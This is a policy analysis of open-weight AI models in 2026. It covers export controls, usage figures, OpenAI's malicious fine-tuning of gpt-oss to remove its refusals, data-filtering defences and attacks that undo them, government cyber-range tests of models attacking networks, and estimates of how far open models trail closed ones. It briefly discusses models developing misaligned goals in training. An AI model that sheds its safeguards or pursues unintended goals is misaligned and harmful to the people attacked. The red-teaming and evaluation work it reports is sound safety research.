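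The United States barred sales of the H800 to China in 2023 and announced further limits on advanced chips in November 2026. Chinese substitutes are weaker: Huawei's Ascend chips deliver about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's older H100 when running models. The controls should hold Chinese developers back for as long as they remain in force and Chinese chipmakers trail, which is likely to be years. But Chinese developers can get around them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand. DeepSeek trained R1 on only 512 chips at a time, and export controls can hardly keep so few out of a country. The controls also don't slow American open-weight developers, although Kotasthane and colleagues rank those developers' models behind Chinese ones.

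Cost may be harder to escape. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of around $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026, more than thirty times the roughly $6 million reported for V3-Base, though the two figures may not cover the same expenses. A company that gives its model away has to recover that money some other way. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* notes that Chinese models attract heavy traffic but struggle to make money, because foreign models remain highly competitive for valuable work. This pressure will probably last and drive start-ups out of the market or into deals with richer companies, though it is much less of a threat to Alibaba.

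Even so, the level of the best open model depends on whichever capable developer is most willing to publish. If nine out of ten stop releasing open models and the tenth continues, everyone can still download the tenth's model. Pressure that reduces the number of open developers therefore has little effect on the lag until it stops the last one.

Leading developers can also hide what they know. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of its reasoning, which made the reasoning harder to copy. The NSA, CISA and FBI want American companies to go further by watching for suspicious accounts, sharing what they find and subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers will sometimes affect honest customers who ask a lot of questions. Secrecy can also only delay copying, because a company can't hide the outputs it sells, and Cloutier and colleagues think that no method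 stays secret forever. A developer can stop distillation completely only by keeping a model in-house, where it earns nothing from customers. If leading developers did that routinely, open models might stay close to the best models on sale while falling further behind the best that exist.

The remaining possibility is that the companies now publishing open models stop doing so. Moonshot and Baidu went from closed to open, while Meta, once the leading advocate of open weights, now also releases proprietary models. Yang's remark about laggards suggests that success would lead a company to close its models, because a developer that reaches the frontier has something worth charging for. Kotasthane and colleagues expect the Chinese government to start restricting releases around late 2028, once fewer companies remain for it to coordinate. Companies might then sell access to a new model for six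 months before publishing its weights. But Kotasthane and colleagues also argue that a company that closes its models too early loses its users to the next open one. They compare this to solar panels, which China kept exporting because its manufacturers depended on foreign sales.

This force has the best chance of all of these of lasting, because it gets stronger as open developers improve. For the same reason, it would arrive late, and the good models already published by then would stay in circulation.

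### How widely people use open models

R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2025, making it the site's most popular open-weight model at the time. Alibaba's Qwen family has since passed a billion total downloads and overtaken Llama. Users have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Qwen models, and roughly 40% of new modified language models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because someone may download a model many times without running it, or download it once and serve thousands of people.

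Most figures on actual use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. In August 2026, seven of its ten most used models, by tokens, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, and one DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion. Yicai Global, which reported these numbers, does not separate open models from closed ones. A year earlier, the whole marketplace had handled about 7 trillion tokens a week.

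OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers are not typical. Its figures leave out use through ChatGPT and other apps, AI companies' own APIs, the big cloud companies and people's own machines. Developers who compare models there probably care more than most about price, and people also use more tokens when models are cheap. OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens a week come to 30 trillion a day. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

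These numbers show that open models are in heavy commercial use. They are much weaker evidence of use beyond anyone's control, because a request through OpenRouter or Fireworks still runs on a company's server.

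## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the attempt to judge a release in advance

A developer that publishes weights has to judge the risks once, before release. It also has to assume that users will run the model without the developer's server-side filters and may train the model to stop refusing requests.

The published version's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a hostile user will end up with. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers had mostly published only that rate, and gives Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. The study, which OpenAI published in August 2025 along with its gpt-oss models, estimates how dangerous a hostile user could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

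### Building the hostile version

To find out, the OpenAI team played the attacker, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The team used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match.

The team first trained the model further until it almost never refused requests, without making it less capable. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also tracks self-improvement, but the team left that out because the model was far below the level of concern and they doubted that extra fine-tuning would raise it to that level.

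The policy calls that level "High" capability. In biology, a model has High capability if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both domains, so a model that did worse than o3 was probably below High too. By then OpenAI had a stronger system, ChatGPT Agent, which it was treating as High in biology.

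For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. On four in-house tests, this hostile version scored one point higher than o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three. It was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. "Below o3" is a fair summary of the in-house results but slightly understates the model's performance on the SecureBio tests.

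The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, and it hardly improved. It scored below o3 on every test, and in five simulated computer networks neither model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching published code for flaws, but would struggle to make them unnoticed on a live system.

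According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. OpenAI published the weights.

### The marginal-risk argument

Staying below High was only half of OpenAI's case. The other half compared gpt-oss with models that people already had, to estimate its marginal risk. Because nobody can recall an open model, Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. The reasoning goes like this:

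1. Estimate what a capable attacker could do with the new model after modifying it.
2. Estimate what the same attacker could do with the open models that people have already downloaded.
3. Subtract the second from the first. If little is left, withholding the new model protects almost nobody, because the attacker will use one of the others.
4. Publish if the remaining difference is small enough for the benefits of release to outweigh it.

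For step 2, the team tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The hostile gpt-oss was generally the best in biology. It matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, was slightly better than R1-0528 at finding protocol errors, and clearly beat all three models on a new set of troubleshooting questions. Biologists had written these questions from protocols that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. On SecureBio's tests, the hostile gpt-oss beat R1-0528 by about 3 to 5 points, even when R1 also had a browser.

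These gaps probably overstate what gpt-oss added. The team fine-tuned only their own model, so they compared a worst-case version of gpt-oss with ordinary versions of its rivals. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss without a browser. The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

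The argument is sound if step 2 leaves out closed models, and it is hard to see what withholding gpt-oss would have prevented in August 2025. An attacker who tricks a hosted model into helping might do as well as one with an open model, but the company can ban that attacker or switch the model off, and nobody can do that with an open model. A developer that counts closed models as already available ignores this difference. OpenAI avoided this mistake by using o3 to judge how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms and open models to judge what it added.

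### What can go wrong after release day

The estimate applies to August 2025, but people can keep improving the model for as long as anyone has a copy. Wallace and colleagues list several things that might raise its abilities beyond what they measured: more and better training data, software that splits a job among several copies of the model, specialist tools, and further training on the kinds of documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attacks also get cheaper over time. For example, if the computing needed for a given improvement became three times cheaper each year, an attack that cost $3 million on release day would cost about $110,000 three years later, which many more people could afford.

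A defender of the release can answer that rival models will improve too. If better open models appear within a year, attackers will prefer those, and any risk gpt-oss added at release will shrink towards zero. This argument works well for gpt-oss, but it is a weak defense of open models in general because it relies on other developers having published something more dangerous.

Small additions also accumulate. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 80 points on some biology test, and the best open model scores 50. Every developer follows the rule of publishing a model only if it scores at most 3 points higher than the best open one. The first release could score 53, the next 56, and the tenth 80. Every developer would have followed the rule, and each could truthfully say its own release made little difference. The rule would then be even more permissive, because another model that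 scored 80 would add nothing.

Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute limit, and it would stop the sequence above if every developer observed a similar one. If only one developer does, it can withhold its own model, but the others will continue past 80. That developer must then either stay out of open models or argue that its limit no longer protects anyone.

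Test scores also don't cover everything that makes a model useful to an attacker. One model may be easier to fine-tune than another, cheaper to run or less prone to inventing facts, and Wallace and colleagues accepted that such differences could matter. They also expected the margin to disappear, writing that even small open models might reach High capability at the current pace. Continuing to publish models safely would then require safeguards that stay in place after release.

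### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most promising safeguard of this kind is to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge at all. Safety training usually leaves the knowledge in the weights and teaches the model not to use it, so a little further training can undo that restraint. If the model never learned the material, further training would have to teach it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. (Kyle O'Brien, who led the training, is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.) They trained one model on all of the text and the others after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

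The team filtered the documents in two stages, because examining hundreds of millions of them closely would have taken a lot of computing. A program first searched each one for terms taken from 24,453 specialist documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model, which the team had trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the program had flagged, about 8% of the total.

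The team tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the standard set right, so the team dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

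Next, the team tried to put the knowledge back. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of the missing material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the best of the older methods.

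The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which O'Brien and colleagues say is not a large amount of training. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But the attacker in OpenAI's study had millions to spend. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about the costs, filtering may stop individuals and small groups but only delay a well-funded team.

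Filtering fails more seriously when the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models then did well, because they could use the passage to supply the facts they lacked. An older technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped, and the two defences worked better together than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document doesn't need a model to find it, but that person may well need help understanding it. In OpenAI's study, most of the hostile version's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, and filtering does not prevent either.

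O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, but the invented documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. Text that merely sounded like biology may have helped the models guess.

### Why filtering seemed not to work in gpt-oss

OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data too. It reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had been trained on the full biology data. After the same extra training, the two models did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the datasets had made no substantial difference.

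The most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed too little data. If a fact appears in a hundred documents and half are removed, a model can still learn it from the other fifty, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend heavily on how developers do it. They add that developers seldom disclose how much data they removed, which makes results hard to compare. It is also unclear whether a capable model could work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless texts. If it could, filtering would become less effective as models improved.

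### Results from 2026

Removing whole documents wastes good text, because an otherwise harmless document may contain a few unwanted words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens. According to a later paper, *DETER* (2026), this method removes unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other abilities, and its effect gets stronger as models get larger. The result for larger models is encouraging, since O'Brien and colleagues had tested only fairly small ones. However, the filtering has to start early in training, because delaying it weakens the effect.

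In *DETER*, the developer keeps the dangerous text instead of discarding it, and uses it at intervals during training to push the model away from learning the subject. The aim is a model that lacks the knowledge and is also slow to learn it, so that an attacker needs more fine-tuning than a filtered model would require.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method in which the developer lets the model learn the unwanted subject but confines the knowledge to particular weights, then deletes it before release. The researchers have shown this only on small models, using stand-ins for the unwanted subject such as Spanish or Wikipedia's biology articles. They expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when someone gives the model the missing information.

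Claims about these methods are hard to compare because researchers have tested their own defences against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by applying a common set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Until developers report results on a shared test like this, their claims that a model resists tampering mean little unless they also report who attacked it and how hard the attackers tried.

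### Missing knowledge and misaligned goals

All of this concerns misuse. Leaving out knowledge of pathogens would do little about a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can find and remove most of them. A propensity such as rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any mixture of text. Other researchers had filtered toxic writing out of training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. One suggested reason is that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering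 works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

A misaligned goal is much more like a propensity than like a fact about viruses. No set of documents contains it, and it could develop in later training, when a developer rewards a model for results and the model learns to pursue a slightly different goal. The skills that would make such a model dangerous, such as planning, programming and persuasion, are the ones customers pay for, so no developer will filter them out.

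A biology filter would deprive a misaligned model of one possible weapon, which has some value, but less if the model has internet access and can read about the subject there. Even a perfect filter would therefore do very little for someone who relied on constrained deployment to contain misaligned systems.

### Moonshot's hosted launch and Meta's delay

Few developers have published anything like the gpt-oss study, but a developer can still let outsiders test a model by hosting it first and publishing the weights later. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes for AI testing, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined its hacking abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

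Eleven days is enough to run standard tests but probably not to repeat what OpenAI did, which also takes access to the weights and a lot of computing power. Tests run in that time can prevent harm only if the developer will postpone the release when the results are bad.

Meta waited longer. It launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and said it hoped to open later versions. Fortune (2026) called the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. A company also has commercial reasons to keep a competitive model closed, so the closed launch is not clear evidence of caution about safety.

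Meta did assess the model's risks in chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, the last of which OpenAI's study did not cover. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated the next version "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released it because several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

On 15 October Meta published the weights of version 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights and runs on two Apple desktop computers, so a model of this size no longer needs a data centre. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results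 in a model card, but it made the weights available before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

Version 1.2 was presumably at least as capable as version 1.1, so it may well have been high risk before safeguards too. A downloaded copy has only the safeguards in its weights, and Meta did not mention in its announcement testing how well they withstand malicious fine-tuning.

Meta has kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, cited security and performance as the reasons.

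## How far open models trail closed ones

Meta, like other developers, keeps its stronger model closed. Across the industry, the best downloadable model is nearly always weaker than the best model on sale. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag in months, and their estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten. Much of the variation comes from differences in what they measured.

### Lag in months and gap in points

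Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date D and scores S on some test, and T is the first date on which any closed model scored at least S. Then

lag = D − T.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The model scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests into one number. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March. The lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

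GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level closed models had first reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model that June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, 9 points higher. Fable 5 had come out only a week before GLM-5.2. Its release widened the gap in scores but didn't change the 3.4-month lag, which depends only on when closed models first reached 51. Nobody could yet say how long an open model would take to reach 60.

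Closed models improve in jumps, which can make the lag misleading. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January and the next one scores 58 in May. An open model that scores 50 in June has a lag of five months. One that scores 51 in June has a lag of only one month, although it is 7 points behind the best closed model.

### Results on general tests

Epoch AI has measured the lag twice with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For January 2023 to October 2025, it calculated how much earlier closed models had reached each level of ability that open models reached. Closed models were ahead by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and by an average of 7 points on the index. The gap disappeared for a while in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

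In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

These two results are not good evidence that the lag grew. Four months is well within the earlier confidence interval, and the newer method also counts the time between an open model's release and its replacement by a better one.

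The rule for what counts as catching up matters more. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its data, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If it had required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would have been six months.

The choice of tests can change the answer even more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds lags from 2.2 to 9.8 months for the 23 open models that beat every open model before them. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, had the longest lag. But on scores Epoch AI published in October 2025, closed models first reached V3's level in September 2024, a lag of about three and a half months. One likely reason is that the Artificial Analysis index uses tests hard enough for today's models. Older models score low on them, and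 small differences between low scores mean little.

Predictions from a single index are also risky. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis index and found it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not much trust this date, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December, using a related index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the lag had grown by a day every day since.

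Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady fall in the lag. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Chinese developers therefore account for most of the short lags in 2026, and someone who could not or would not use their models would face a lag of about six months.

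Cloutier and colleagues do find that the gap has narrowed. They compare open models with the first important closed model of each generation. On their scale, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1, while an open model first matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Claude Opus 4.5 began the current generation of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools).

However, leading developers also released closed models more often. Cloutier and colleagues report an average of one release every 120 days in the reasoning generation and every 51 days in the agent generation. Open models matched the pioneer sooner in the agent generation, but doing so took about 2.9 release intervals, up from 2.2, so the leaders had released at least as many newer models by then.

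### Public and private tests

Most of these indexes rely heavily on tests with public questions. Developers can train models on those questions, sometimes by accident, or build practice tasks that closely resemble them.

Around the middle of 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. These estimates come from nine public and eight private tests, with about 110 cases in which an open model first reached a score that a closed one had already reached. On both kinds of test, the lag had been smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and had grown since.

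A similar pattern appears within a single model's results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (public) | 98.6% | 100% |
| PhD-level science questions (public) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7% | 78.0% |

The gap in mathematics scores is very small, but nearly every strong model now gets almost full marks on that test, so it can't show how far ahead the best one is. The private programming test is harder, and the models haven't seen its questions before. CAISI's figures don't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

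Evidence from everyday use is more limited but suggests the same pattern. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they preferred Fable 5 for their own work, partly because of the software that Anthropic provides with it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months in September 2026 on a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

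Private tests have biases that would exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. Closed developers have also had access to some private tests, as OpenAI did to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The private-test estimate of 8 to 10 months may therefore be too high, but the estimate from public tests is probably too low for work that doesn't resemble a test.

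### Hacking tests

Hacking ability could cause serious harm, and two governments have tested it directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reported that recent open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. In the institute's internal tests, the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

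The range from 4 to 7 reflects two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A data analyst could solve the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually take an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty.

The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines divided into four sections. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its score is the average number of steps completed over ten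 attempts.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, and their results show how much its measured lag behind closed models depends on the test. Each lag below is the time from the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched to 16 June 2026.

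| Test | Closed model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Hacking tests combined (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| Work as an agent (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

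The same open model was 3.4 months behind on one measure and almost twice that on another. The lag was longest on the test that requires the most sustained work. One model is not enough to establish a rule, but the result fits the suspicion that open models are better at short problems with clear answers than at long tasks.

### Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones"

In the joint test that UK AISI and CAISI ran in July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

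Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%. But even a low rate can be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. At a 10% chance per attempt, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Attempts with open models can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

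On a real network, failed attempts may alert someone. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure a route through it exists. The result is therefore most relevant to neglected networks and is only weak evidence about well-guarded ones.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model had to build the most powerful attack it could. The stages of an attack range from crashing the program, to reading and changing its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available points, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

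That last result is the clearest support in the hacking tests for the view that open models stay behind. An attack that runs the attacker's code can take over a machine, which is far more serious than crashing a browser. In July 2026 the best closed models could often build attacks that run code, but Kimi K3 could not, even though it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index.

### Hacking results from the autumn

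By October the best open model at hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Barry translates this gap into a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build attacks from known flaws, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains. Some models have scores for only a few of these tests, so differences of two or three points may not be meaningful.

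A lag of six to seven months looks slightly worse for open models than AISI's July figure, but part of the difference is time that passed after GLM-5.3's release. Cloutier and colleagues were already writing about the model in August, and closed models had passed its score in April, so its lag on release day was under five months.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model with that ability. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once,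 the best result it had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models.

AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 had repeated most of the jump on Epoch AI's index. It scored 5 points below Mythos Preview, which had been about seven months ahead of the trend.

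### How hard the testers tried

These figures all depend on how much help the testers gave each model. Lyptus Research, which measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. It also found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

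The length of task that models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months. The larger budget raised it from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 1.8 doublings. That is equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than the whole lag between open and closed models. A tester who gave one side a much larger budget could therefore make the measured lag disappear or double.

Smaller testing choices also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI did not try to maximize the performance of open models, which attackers may try harder to do, and thinks it probably underestimated the models slightly.

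In their hacking tests, CAISI and its British partner switched off the server-side safeguards that customers of American models cannot avoid. This is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but it overstates what a criminal can get from a closed model. Someone whom Anthropic and OpenAI would refuse may find a weaker open model more useful than a stronger closed one. For that person, a capability becomes freely available only when an open model has it, and the earlier closed release may have made little difference.

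### Models that nobody outside can test

Almost all of these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale, but developers have their models before then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5.

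The wait can change the result a great deal. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on Raschka's index, so open models had passed Fable 5 by 4 November at the latest, 148 days after its release. Adding the 114-day wait gives 262 days, or about eight and a half months.

The 148-day figure better measures how long the public has to adapt, since a hospital that wants to protect its network with the best model on sale has only that long. A developer that wants to study a dangerous ability before an outsider can run it without supervision has up to 262 days, and it can share some of that time by giving defenders early access. This longer figure better measures how long a capability stays under someone's control.

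The delay dates back at least to GPT-4, so it does not by itself mean that the true lag is growing. The lag would grow if developers held models back for longer, stopped releasing their best ones, or made faster progress internally. Epoch AI's index would not show any of these changes, because it covers only models with enough public test results.

### From data centres to home computers

The largest open models need servers, whose owners can refuse a customer, so after the lag there is a second, short delay before people can run a similarly capable model on their own hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Developers learn to get more ability out of fewer weights, so a newer small model can match an older large one.

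This finding is more than a year old and rests on test scores, which may make small models look better than they are. If it still holds, any control that depends on server owners lasts only about a year after the first closed model of a given standard is released. After that, anyone with a good home computer could run a model of the same standard without any company knowing.

### Why every capability still arrives

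There is good evidence that open models remain behind closed ones in 2026. All of the general and hacking comparisons found a lag, whether they used public or private tests, and the prediction that it would vanish by December was wrong. The strongest evidence comes from the private tests, "The Last Ones" and the attacks on V8, because they are hard for developers to train for or require sustained work. Scores on familiar mathematics tests are not a reason to doubt the lag.

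The stronger claim, that open models are falling further behind, has less support. On the 17 tests, the lag appears to have grown since R1. But AISI found that it shrank for hacking, Cloutier and colleagues found that it shrank for each generation's first model, and Dborin's average hardly changed. The most reasonable reading is that the lag has stayed at several months, with no clear trend.

If open models trail closed ones by a steady lag, they eventually gain every capability that closed models have, even if they never catch up. With a lag of five months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in April is available to everyone in September. Fable 5 was nine points ahead of GLM-5.2 in June, and a model with downloadable weights had reached Fable 5's level by early November.

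Measured lags may also understate how long open models take to catch up, because they include only the levels that open models have already reached. In December, for example, no open model had matched Fable 5.2's score, so that lag could not yet be measured. Some abilities may take much longer than average to match, especially those that depend on huge amounts of computing or on data that only a few companies have. Open models will also keep catching up only if capable developers continue to publish their weights.

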